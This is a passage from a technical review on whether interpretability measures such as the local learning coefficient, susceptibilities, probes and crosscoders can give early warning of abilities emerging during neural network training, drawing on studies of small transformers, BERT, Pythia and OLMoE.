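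In another case the coefficients pointed to a circuit that nobody had described. To isolate simple multigrams, Wang and colleagues measured the loss on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can learn only the simpler patterns. From around LM3, the first-layer multigram heads held less and less information about these patterns, even though removing the heads still made the network worse at predicting multigrams. The researchers suspected that the heads had begun to help second-layer heads predict more complex sequences, such as nested brackets, where the network has to track which brackets are still open. They removed the first-layer heads' contribution to one second-layer head at successive checkpoints and confirmed that it came to depend on them for nested brackets at about the expected time.

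This result is stronger than matching stages to a known circuit, because the coefficient was measured before the mechanism was identified. The result concerns what heads do, not when an ability will appear. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing how the curves changed over training, so the method as they used it classifies heads in a finished run.

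### Two heads learning to sort

A falling LLC is easier to interpret in a simpler network. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. To continue the sorted list, a head should attend to the smallest number in the unsorted list that is larger than the number just written, and copy it. If the unsorted list is 8, 3, 5 and the network has just written 3, the head should attend to 5.

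Training went through three stages. In the first hundred steps the network learned to sort, and the LLC rose quickly. Then the loss and the LLC levelled off while the two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Finally each head came to handle its own ranges, and the LLC fell. Urdshals and Urdshals call this vocabulary-splitting and regard it as a simpler solution than the overlapping one. It also appeared without weight decay, though less clearly, so weight decay is not the only cause.

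The LLC also fell slightly in a network with a single head, so a fall does not always mean that heads have divided the numbers between them. The LLC was still more informative than a simpler measure of complexity, the rank of the heads' weight matrices, which counts the independent directions they use. In one set-up, the rank dropped while the network was sorting with only 20% accuracy, and the LLC began to fall only later, when the heads divided the numbers.

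When the training lists contained numbers that were closer together, with an average gap of about 2.2 instead of 4.7, a fourth stage followed. One head gradually lost its share of the numbers, until the other head copied all of them. The first head then slightly lowered the scores of the numbers it attended to, a behaviour called copy-suppression that researchers had earlier found in GPT-2. The LLC fell further than in the first run, and as it fell, the network got worse at sorting lists with ordinary gaps, much as the regression transformer had lost robustness.

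Urdshals and Urdshals saw a network adopt one arrangement and then abandon it, and suspected that the gaps in the training lists determined the final arrangement. They varied the gaps and found that the ranges each head covered grew with the average gap. Among datasets with similar average gaps, those whose gaps varied least left one head almost switched off, those with more variation produced copy-suppression, and those with the most produced vocabulary-splitting. These results link the training data to the structure that forms, but not to the training step at which it forms.

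Urdshals and Urdshals placed their stage boundaries partly by eye, using plots of the heads' weights as well as the curves, so their stages are less objective than those of the language model. They note that a rule based only on the curves' peaks and troughs would have missed the stage in which the heads overlap.

They also tested whether the change between solutions is reversible. Further training on closely spaced lists turned a vocabulary-splitting network into a copy-suppressing one, but further training on ordinary lists did not turn it back. They suggest that the copy-suppressing solution may be harder to leave because it has a much lower LLC and so occupies a broader region of weights. Their other explanation, which does not involve the LLC, is that a head can lose its ranges bit by bit until none are left, but a head that suppresses every number has no equally gradual way back to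 copying some of them.

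## Does the learning coefficient give advance warning?

The LLC can be estimated without knowing the circuit in advance, so Hoogland and colleagues offer it as an "unsupervised" alternative to the measures built for grokking and induction heads. In principle it could reveal a change that nobody was looking for, but they expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce a separate stage in the LLC curve.

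### Spotting a plateau during the run

The main weakness is timing, because the stage boundaries are plateaus in a smoothed curve, and later checkpoints help both to smooth the curve and to locate the plateaus. In the language model, the LLC dipped slightly before the induction heads formed, and the dip ended at step 8,500. Someone watching the run could not have known that the dip was over, or that it was more than noise, until the curve had clearly risen again.

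The delay might be acceptable, because the next stage lasted another 8,500 steps and an alarm soon after it began would still have come before the induction heads had finished forming. But the alarm would have shown only that some new stage had started. In the two runs that Hoogland and colleagues describe in detail, two of the eight boundaries were followed by stages in which they found no change.

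*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that researchers have matched LLC changes to known events only after training, and that prediction of a transition before it occurs "has not yet been demonstrated". To test for advance warning, researchers would need to set an alarm rule that uses only past checkpoints, apply it unchanged to new runs, and compare its lead time with that of signals that take less compute, as Howe did for the previous-token head.

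### Measuring away from a minimum

It is also unclear what the estimates measure in the middle of training, when the weights are rarely at the local minimum that the definition assumes. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates how the usual estimator behaves on a slope. The perturbed weights drift downhill, so their average loss can fall below the checkpoint's and make the estimate negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

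An invented example with one weight shows how the result depends on the strength of the pull back towards the checkpoint. The constant that sets how strongly sampling favours low loss is 100. The first column gives the typical distance the weight would stray if only the pull and the noise acted on it.

| Typical distance | Estimate at the minimum of w² (true LLC 0.5) | Estimate on a straight slope of 0.1 |
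|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | −4 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | −1 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.25 |

A stronger pull reduces the error from the slope, but it also lowers the estimate at a true minimum. Estimates from different checkpoints are therefore comparable only if they use the same settings, and even then a change in the estimate may partly reflect a change in the slope of the loss.

Hoogland and colleagues defend using the estimator throughout training. They note that Lau and colleagues recovered the coefficient of a nearby minimum from trained weights, that Chen and colleagues got reliable results throughout training, and that their own estimates were stable when the pull was strong enough. Stability alone is weak evidence, because a strong pull steadies the estimate whether or not it still measures the LLC. The recurrence of the stages across seeds is better evidence, as is the fact that they mostly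 matched changes inside the network. The curve is therefore a useful indicator even if its values are not true LLCs.

Cai proposes a different estimator, which uses the variance of the loss among the disturbed weights and so does not need the checkpoint's own loss. This variance also includes noise from differences between batches of examples, which Cai measured and subtracted. In five networks trained on handwritten digits, the corrected curve fell and then rose again, while the uncorrected curve kept falling from epoch 40 to epoch 100, so a rule based on turning points would have missed the turn without the correction. At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value.

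### Testing the samplers against known values

The estimate also depends on the sampler, the algorithm that disturbs the weights. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks of up to about 100 million weights, in which they constructed solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate. Lau and colleagues had also used deep linear networks, but they compared their estimates with the lowest LLC that any perfect solution could have, and the solution being measured may have a higher one.

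Every sampler could give accurate estimates on average at some step size. The standard one, SGLD, was hard to use because many of its runs failed numerically at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. Two samplers that adapt the step size for each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They were also better at ranking solutions by LLC, which matters more than exact values when a researcher is following an LLC curve.

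Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer one of these two, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, because its failures are easy to spot. If the step size is too large, its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum by orders of magnitude. In a four-layer language model, where the true LLC is unknown, it gave consistent curves for single attention heads. Plain SGLD gave inconsistent curves and could return plausible but wrong values with no sign of error. Hoogland and colleagues used an SGLD-based estimator for their five stages, so repeating their analysis with the newer sampler would be a useful check.

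The errors also depended on how degenerate the solution was. SGLD underestimated the LLC for highly degenerate solutions but was accurate for less degenerate ones, while the adaptive samplers overestimated it for the less degenerate solutions. Either bias could exaggerate a fall in the LLC as a network becomes more degenerate. There is also no proof that any of these samplers should work. The existing guarantees assume that the gradient doesn't grow too fast, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this assumption fails for deep linear networks with more than one layer.

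Choosing the sampler's settings can also involve hindsight. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 0.003 to 0.00001 across five experiments. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes looking for settings that keep the sampler stable at every checkpoint of a model, and leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work. A developer in the middle of a run doesn't have the later checkpoints, so they would have to reuse settings from an earlier run, which might not work.

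### A general solution that forms and then disappears

The LLC may be more useful for predicting which solutions a network will pass through than for dating the change. The most detailed attempt is by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They used a version of the regression task in which the hidden multipliers come from a fixed list. If the list contains only 2 and 3, and the context shows the noisy pair (1, 3.2), a network can solve the task in two ways:

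- It can memorise the list and choose the multiplier that fits best, which gives an estimate very close to 3.
- It can use a general method called ridge regression, which fits any multiplier but leans slightly towards zero. With the noise level used in the study, this gives 2.84.

Memorising is more accurate for multipliers on the list, but it fails on new ones. The real experiments replace each multiplier with a set of eight numbers, called a task. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and also on an unlimited supply of tasks.

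With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached the general method and then abandoned it for memorising, so their loss on new tasks fell and then rose again. With 362 or more, they reached the general method and stayed there. Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and complexity in the free-energy formula:

| Tasks on the list | Memorising compared with the general method | Expected course of training |
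|---|---|---|
| Few | Much lower loss, much lower LLC | Straight to memorising |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher LLC | General method first, then memorising |
| Many | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | General method until training ends |

According to the formula, the more accurate solution takes over once ln(n)/n falls below the gap in loss divided by the gap in LLC, where n is the number of examples. If the loss gap is 0.01 and the LLC gap is 10, as in the earlier free energy example, this happens at about 9,100 examples. If the loss gap is 0.001 instead, it happens at about 117,000. A longer list makes the general method almost as good as memorising, so the switch should come later.

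Little of this was a forecast, because earlier studies had already reported both the temporary general solution and the number of tasks above which it lasts. Carroll and colleagues then checked whether the losses and LLCs followed the pattern that the explanation implies. The gap in loss did shrink as the list grew. The LLC of the memorising networks rose with the length of the list, and it passed that of the general solution at about the list length where the temporary phase began to appear. However, it unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, which may mean that the networks had not fully memorised the longer lists.

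Carroll and colleagues measured these LLCs in fully trained networks and did not calculate the step at which any network would switch. The formula also implies that the general method should always be replaced eventually, but above the threshold it never was. They suggest that the cause could be limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the network's ability to change, or a real difference between ordinary training and Bayesian inference, but they could not tell which.

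### Why the formula cannot date grokking

Grokking runs in the opposite direction, from a memorising solution to a general one. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) treat it as a move from a higher-LLC solution to a lower-LLC one. They derived formulas for the LLC of both kinds of solution in a simple two-layer network trained on modular addition.

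Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so the loss terms in their free energies nearly cancel. The remaining term, the difference in LLC multiplied by ln n, favours the general solution at every n above 1. The formula's two main terms therefore contain no crossover from memorising to generalising that could be used to predict when the jump happens. A network memorises first because of how gradient descent moves through the weights, which the formula doesn't describe.

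Cullen and colleagues likewise hold that the LLC determines which solution is statistically preferred, while training dynamics determine when the network moves to it. They report that LLC curves estimated from training data track the onset of generalisation and correlate with how severe the grokking is under different settings. Such a measure can help explain the onset, but forecasting it requires a measure that changes earlier. Carroll and colleagues note that smaller terms in the free energy can account for some falls in the LLC, but researchers understand these terms less well, and the falls still lack a full theory.

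### Susceptibilities

Even a timely change in the LLC would not show what the network was learning. Susceptibilities attempt to show this by measuring how strongly a component, such as an attention head, is involved in predicting a particular token in a particular context. Researchers perturb the weights, as in LLC estimation, and measure both the rise in overall loss caused by changing that component alone and the rise in loss on the chosen token beyond the overall rise. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between these two quantities.

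Suppose three disturbances of one head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on "fox" in "red fox saw red fox" by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The loss on "fox" then rises by 0, 0.2 and 0.4 more than the overall loss. The covariance between this excess and the rise in overall loss is about 0.013, so the susceptibility is about −0.013. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict "fox", and a positive value suggests that the head works against that prediction.

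In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) applied this to the language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in context gets 16 susceptibilities. They mapped the tokens at successive checkpoints using UMAP, which places similar lists of numbers close together in a plane. Tokens that complete a repeated pair separated from the rest between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed.

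The average susceptibilities for these tokens began to change slowly around step 2,000, about 6,500 steps before the stage in which the induction heads formed. This could be an early sign, but the researchers had already sorted the tokens into categories, including induction, and someone waiting for an unknown ability would not know which average to watch.

In the maps, a group of spaces and line breaks also unexpectedly split off from the other tokens. These were the ones that followed other spacing tokens. By the end of training, tokens further out in this "spacing fin" tended to follow longer runs of spaces, which suggests that the network had learned to count them. Maps for three other seeds looked similar. This is an advantage over a single LLC curve, because the maps revealed a kind of text that nobody had thought to study. But Wang and colleagues can't fully explain the mechanism.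 They also studied only a small model, and they warn that UMAP can distort distances and that the way they split text into tokens probably made spaces more prominent.

### The dispute over singular learning theory

Some critics doubt the theory behind all of these measurements. The best-known criticism, Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), concerns why neural networks do well on unseen data. Singular learning theory implies that a Bayesian learner with enough data will favour solutions with a low learning coefficient. Skalse objects that such solutions need not be simple in any ordinary sense.

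Skalse's counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials. The multiplier of x⁴ is the product of five parameters, so one can double one parameter and halve another without changing the polynomial. Skalse argues that this freedom gives a needlessly complicated polynomial a lower learning coefficient than a simple one that fits the data equally well. On this view, the mapping from a model's parameters to functions is what matters, and the theory explains too little about it. Skalse also objects that the main results hold in the limit of infinite data, where older theories already explain why learning works.

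Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the work by Hoogland and colleagues, replied in the post's comments that the coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a given model, and was never meant to measure the simplicity of a function in itself. But Murfet agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, and that some popular accounts had misled readers. Murfet sees the theory's current value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse also expects it to be useful there, so their dispute does little to undermine using the LLC to study training.

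Two other objections matter more for forecasting. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a post by Dmitry Vaintrob, argues that with finite data the theory's approximations can be very inaccurate for models with many weights. The second objection is that networks learn by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. Skalse considers the two similar enough, but another commenter on Skalse's post replied that the difference is essential for explaining why networks that could learn modular addition sometimes memorise instead.

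Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, partly defend the comparison with Bayesian inference. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the LLC affects how easily the weights can move. Under their assumptions, the weights settle into a version of the Bayesian distribution that gives less probability to regions gradient descent can't easily reach. They also tested the model in experiments. However, the model describes where training settles in the long run, and it assumes that the LLC is roughly constant nearby, which they say tends to hold away from phase transitions. It therefore supports the comparison mainly between transitions, when there is no sudden change to predict.

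## Do mechanistic measures work in the pretraining of larger models?

Most forecasts so far concern small networks trained on artificial tasks. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict general text. The model usually sees each text about once and learns many things at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that no study has yet shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to pretraining. Researchers have still found internal changes that come before changes in behaviour, mostly in how models learn grammar.

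### Attention to grammar in BERT

BERT is an older kind of language model that fills in blanked-out words instead of predicting the next one. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained its standard version, which has about 110 million weights, with three seeds. In trained BERT models, some attention heads link words that are grammatically related. In "the old dog chased cats", one head might link "old" to "dog" and another "cats" to "chased". The researchers call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they used the attention patterns to guess which word each word depends on, and counted how often the guess was right. To measure grammatical ability, they gave the model pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical, and checked whether it scored that one higher.

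Both measures rose abruptly during a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score jumped first and levelled off, and grammatical ability began to rise while the loss was still falling, so the lead was less than 10,000 steps. The order was the same in all three seeds, and the curves looked similar in BERT models that other researchers had trained.

Chen and colleagues dated each change to the step where the curve's slope increased most, so their method needs later checkpoints. Suppose a score is 20 at step 15,000, 22 at step 20,000 and 45 at step 25,000. The slope increases most at step 20,000, but nobody can know this before step 25,000, and a sharper bend could still come later. However, the attention score can be computed during training, so a researcher could build an alarm from it by fixing a threshold in advance.

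Chen and colleagues also intervened. They added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words, and compared the models after 100,000 steps:

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

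When the penalty was on throughout training, grammatical ability never jumped. These models still scored 0.67, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they learned some grammar in another way. The penalty also discourages attention to words that are informative for many reasons, so the result is good evidence that the ability depends on information from those words, but weaker evidence that it depends on specialised heads.

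A brief penalty made the attention pattern appear sooner and more strongly, while longer penalties delayed it or, if long enough, blocked it. The models turned out worst when the researchers removed the penalty at around step 6,000, just as a rival strategy was forming. The small benefit of the 3,000-step penalty faded with longer training.

Causal evidence therefore supports syntactic attention as a precursor in a model trained on ordinary text. Syntactic attention is less useful for comparing runs, because the attention scores did not correlate with the models' abilities across seeds.

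### When the output lags behind

When a transition happens can also depend on the last step of the computation. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Learning to Read Out*, using Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and a 7-billion-weight OLMo model. After its last layer, a model has a list of activations called the hidden state. To get each token's logit, it multiplies this list, number by number, with a row of weights for that token and adds up the products. The model also has to learn these rows, which are called the readout.

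In an invented example, the hidden state is (2, 1), and subtracting the row for "is" from the row for "are" gives (−1, 1). The difference in logits is −2 + 1 = −1, so the model prefers "is". If training changes the difference between the rows to (1, 1), the same hidden state gives a logit difference of 2 + 1 = 3, and the model prefers "are". An observer who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the model had just learned to recognise a plural subject, although the hidden state had not changed.

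He and colleagues found a real case of this in Pythia's 1-billion-weight model. At step 1,000, given "The keys to the cabinet", the model gave "is" a higher probability than "are". When they applied the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state, "are" got the higher probability. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state, to tell singular subjects from plural ones. In the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights, the probe could distinguish them earlier in training than the models' own outputs did.

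A probe could therefore give earlier notice of an ability than a behavioural test. Researchers need labelled examples of the ability to train the probe, but they don't need to know the circuit behind it. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model, which may not yet use it.

In the Pythia models, the readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. To test whether the readout affects timing, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million weights that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the gap between probe and output closed sooner, but the final loss changed little. They trained each model only once, so they could not compare these differences with the variation between seeds.

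Steps 512 to 1,600 overlap with the period in which Pythia models form induction heads. Prefix-matching scores are computed without the readout, but copy advantage and most tests of grammar depend on it. When an internal measure changes before a behavioural one, part of the delay may therefore come from a slow readout.

### Following features across checkpoints

Probes and attention scores only detect what researchers already know to look for. A crosscoder can find features that researchers haven't specified in advance. Features are directions in a network's activations that often correspond to something recognisable. The crosscoder learns one large dictionary of features for several checkpoints and reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from a small number of those features. Because the checkpoints share a dictionary, researchers can see whether a feature at one checkpoint is still there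 at another.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion weights. They estimated how much removing each feature would hurt the model's choice between a right and a wrong verb form, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect. If a feature's effect is 0.2 at the first checkpoint and 0.1 at each of two later ones, the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%.

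In Pythia, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. At 1 billion tokens, many of the important features responded to particular words or word pieces, such as "woman" or "-ans". By 4 billion, the model also relied on broader features, such as one for plural nouns that refer to people. This is a plausible account of how agreement develops, but it doesn't show that the features came before the ability. The readout also changed most within this interval, which may explain part of the rise in accuracy.

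The method is also retrospective. Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints after seeing where accuracy and activations had changed, and a shared dictionary can be fitted only once all its checkpoints exist. They found features from very early checkpoints the hardest to interpret, but a forecaster would need those most. Fitting one dictionary to a single layer across three checkpoints took about 12 hours on a data-centre GPU.

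False alarms would be another difficulty, because features kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, the features that mattered for different languages overlapped much more at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. An alarm triggered by the appearance of important new features would have gone off during this period, although no jump in agreement followed.

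*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also uses crosscoders and describes a statistical learning phase followed by a feature-learning phase. Most features begin to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones appear later. Detecting the point when most features begin to form may be useful, but it cannot identify which ability will emerge because so many features change at once.

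Broader measures have a similar limitation. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured how many directions the hidden states of OLMo and Pythia models effectively use. While the loss fell almost steadily, this number collapsed, then grew as the models memorised short word sequences, then shrank as they got better at using distant context. These phases correlate with broad kinds of learning, not with particular abilities.

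In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied mainly small transformers on algorithmic tasks. Attention patterns improved during the plateau, before the loss dropped, and intervening on attention changed how long the plateau lasted. The networks also produced repetitive outputs, and their hidden states for different tokens became nearly parallel. Gopalani and Hu also found repetition and near-parallel hidden states in the early pretraining of Pythia and OLMo. These are signs of a plateau, but they do not show when it will end.

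### A grammar with calculable stages

Nobody can write down all the rules behind ordinary text, so it is hard to say what a language model still has to learn. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, avoided this problem by using an artificial grammar. The models were small GPT-2-style transformers, so the experiments are closer to those on grokking than to large-scale pretraining. Still, they show what a forecast could look like if the structure of the data were known.

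Three layers of rules generate each sentence from one hidden symbol. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three others, so a sentence has 8 to 27 tokens. The model has to predict the last token from all the others. Three neighbouring tokens can look like a phrase by chance, so the model sometimes needs the rest of the sentence to identify the real phrases.

The best possible method is the inside–outside algorithm, which makes two passes:

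1. The inside pass works upwards from the tokens. For each stretch of the sentence, it calculates how likely each hidden symbol would be to produce that stretch.
2. The outside pass works back down. It uses the rest of the sentence to rule out phrases that do not fit, and arrives at probabilities for the missing token.

The models learned to approximate this in stages. They first used only the last few tokens, then wider and wider context, and the loss plateaued after each step. Parley calculated the heights of these plateaus from the grammar. In a simplified example, a model that can't narrow down eight equally likely tokens has a loss of ln 8, or 2.08. If context narrows the choice to three equally likely tokens, the loss falls to ln 3, or 1.10. Parley also probed one checkpoint from each stage and confirmed that the model represented the corresponding hidden symbols. By the last stage,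 the middle layers held the most abstract symbols and the later layers refined the prediction.

The calculation gives the level of each plateau and what the model has to learn to leave it, but not how long the plateau will last. Parley leaves to future work a precise theory of how many examples each stage requires. For ordinary text, where the rules are unknown, the calculation cannot give even the plateau levels.

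### Delayed generalisation in OLMoE

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) makes the largest claim for grokking in pretraining. It studies ten checkpoints from the public training run of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

Li and colleagues counted a training text as memorised once its loss fell and stayed low. They grouped texts by when this happened and matched each group with similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the matching texts levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model memorised later. The researchers call this local grokking because accuracy rose at different times for different groups.

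The resemblance to grokking on modular addition is loose. A network trained on addition sees the same sums thousands of times, while OLMoE saw most texts about once. Its loss on a text could be low before it had trained on that text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of "memorisation" does not come from overfitting or repetition. Some earlier studies would have counted it as generalisation.

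Their measure compares the experts the model uses for different texts. They list the most heavily used experts in every layer for each text, then count the changes needed to turn one text's list into another's. If one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in three layers and another uses 3, 2 and 5, the distance is 1. The average distance was low at the start of training, rose as the model memorised texts, and fell afterwards. The fall suggests that the model was handling different texts in increasingly similar ways.

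After accuracy had begun its sustained rise, distance and accuracy had a correlation of between −0.93 and −0.98 in four subject areas. Training loss tracked accuracy much less consistently. These high figures are weak evidence for forecasting, for several reasons:

- Li and colleagues left out the checkpoints before the rise, which are the ones that a forecast would have to use.
- Few checkpoints remained. For two of the subject areas they report a rank correlation of −0.9487, exactly what four checkpoints would give if two were tied on one measure and the order were otherwise perfect. Any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly over so few points.
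- A low distance is ambiguous, since it occurs both at the very start of training and late in it.
- They chose the memorised texts partly by comparing each text's loss with its loss at the final checkpoint, which nobody has during the run.

The measure may still help track a model's progress with little compute and without running benchmarks. It should be grouped, as evidence about prediction, with measures that change at the same time as the behaviour.

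### How far the evidence goes

The main studies differ in how large their models were and in whether the internal change came first:

| Study | Largest model (weights) | Measure | Did it move before the behaviour? | Runs behind this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 110 million | Attention to grammatical neighbours | Yes, by less than 10,000 steps | Three seeds, plus independently trained models |
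| He and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Probe for singular or plural subject | Yes | One public run at each of two sizes |
| Bayazit and colleagues | About 1 billion | Crosscoder features | Not shown | One public run from each of three families |
| Parley | Small GPT-2-style models | Calculated plateau levels and probes | Levels calculated from the grammar, but not times | Runs on one artificial grammar |
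| Li and colleagues | 7 billion | Similarity of expert choices | No, it moved with accuracy | One public run |

Unlike Howe's work on induction heads in small networks, none of these studies fixed an alarm threshold and then tested it on a new run. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all evidence for early warnings is similarly retrospective. The survey also notes that the version of the LLC for single attention heads takes a lot of compute and has so far been demonstrated only on toy models.

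### Many small transitions in one smooth curve

The loss of a large model usually falls smoothly, which could mean that large models have few abrupt transitions, or that the loss averages over many of them. Suppose the loss is an average over 50 skills, and the loss on each skill falls suddenly from 2 to 0 at a different time. The average then falls in 50 steps of 0.04, which would look smooth on an ordinary plot.

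Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes with a method called POLCA. It finds directions in weight space along which the loss has high curvature. For each training example, it estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement along each direction, because predicting a single token can depend on several skills learned at different times. It then groups examples whose loss along one direction changes at the same time.

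They first tested POLCA on a network with 9 million weights that added three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, carries made up no more than 51% of any group. With POLCA, carries made up 97% of one group. More than a third of the POLCA groups also changed abruptly after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary curves did. In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups that corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

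This is good evidence that small language models go through transitions that don't show in their loss curves. It also makes forecasting harder, because an internal signal that responds to any transition could be triggered many times in one run. POLCA uses the whole run to decide which directions to keep, so it is not a forecasting method. In the arithmetic experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues also measured the loss on every token every 20 steps. They warn that measuring this often, and calculating the directions, may take too much compute for larger models.

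### One run and few checkpoints

Public checkpoints are much further apart than that. Pythia has none between steps 512 and 1,000, and the first OLMo checkpoint probably comes after induction heads have formed. Li and colleagues had ten checkpoints for the whole of OLMoE's training. If a precursor and an ability both appear between two checkpoints, nobody can tell which came first. Developers can save checkpoints more often in their own runs, or calculate a low-compute score during training, so this problem limits public research more than it limits developers.

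A large run happens only once, and this is harder to get around. Zhao and colleagues compared 80 retrained versions of a 500-million-weight model, and the split into successes and failures depended on how much of the data consisted of multiple-choice questions. At 10%, one group never learned to answer in the required format. At 5%, almost all of them failed, and above 20%, all of them succeeded. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format in all 80 versions at 10%, but it also split into groups with less of this data.

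The training loss varied smoothly across the 80 versions, with no sign of this split. A developer could therefore see an ordinary loss curve and still not know which group the run belonged to. Near such a boundary, even a good forecast made before training could give only a probability that the ability will appear.

Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split in models trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Most of the six-layer models learned the correct rule, but some consistently applied the wrong one. An alarm that detects rule learning would be of little use here unless it could tell the two rules apart.

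The evidence on full pretraining runs is more reassuring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that abilities generally emerged at similar stages across runs with different seeds, although a few runs differed substantially. Seeds may matter most for abilities close to the limit of what a model's size and data allow, which are also the abilities whose emergence is hardest to predict by other means.

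### Practical obstacles, or too many circuits?

On an optimistic reading of this record, the obstacles are practical. Developers can save more checkpoints, and they often train smaller models before a large one. Most abilities have no known precursor, but researchers have had to search for precursors largely by hand. Automated circuit discovery, which searches a trained network for the components that produce a behaviour, could speed up this work. Bayazit and colleagues suggest extending their work from single features to circuits. Researchers could look for a circuit in a small model, find which part forms first, and watch for that part in the large run.

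A few cases besides induction heads and syntactic attention are encouraging. In another study by Zucchet and colleagues, cited in the survey, attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the model's factual knowledge improved rapidly. Larger models may also behave more consistently than small ones, as in the experiment where all 80 versions of the 1.5-billion-weight model succeeded.

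This approach works only if the small model has the ability, and the circuit may also change with size. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same. An alarm would therefore have to track a function, such as attention to the previous token, rather than a particular head.

On a pessimistic reading, most abilities in large models depend on too many circuits for any one measure to show when they emerge. Answering a question about chemistry may require grammar, many separate facts, arithmetic and following the format. Each can develop at a different time, and Kangaslahti and colleagues found signs of this even for single tokens in small models. Behaviour can also change sharply even when each component changes gradually. The survey points out that in some controlled experiments, many attention heads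 gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sudden transition.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give some support to this view, although they are optimistic about theory in general. They argue that the main difficulty in understanding training is complexity, since researchers can already record every weight and activation. They expect successful theories to describe coarse averages, much as physics describes a gas without following each molecule. Such a theory might predict a model's overall loss accurately but not when a particular ability will appear.

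Some forecasts already work without knowledge of circuits. In one method the survey describes, researchers fine-tune small models on a task and measure how much earlier the ability then appears. From this they can predict whether the ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. A mechanistic precursor would have to add something to this, such as the point in the run when an ability will appear, or a warning of an ability that nobody thought to test for.

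The optimistic reading is more convincing for narrow abilities that depend on one hard-to-form circuit, such as copying a repeated sequence. The pessimistic reading better fits broad abilities such as few-shot learning, which improved slowly for most of Pythia's training and so had no single moment to predict.

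## Can they warn of unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

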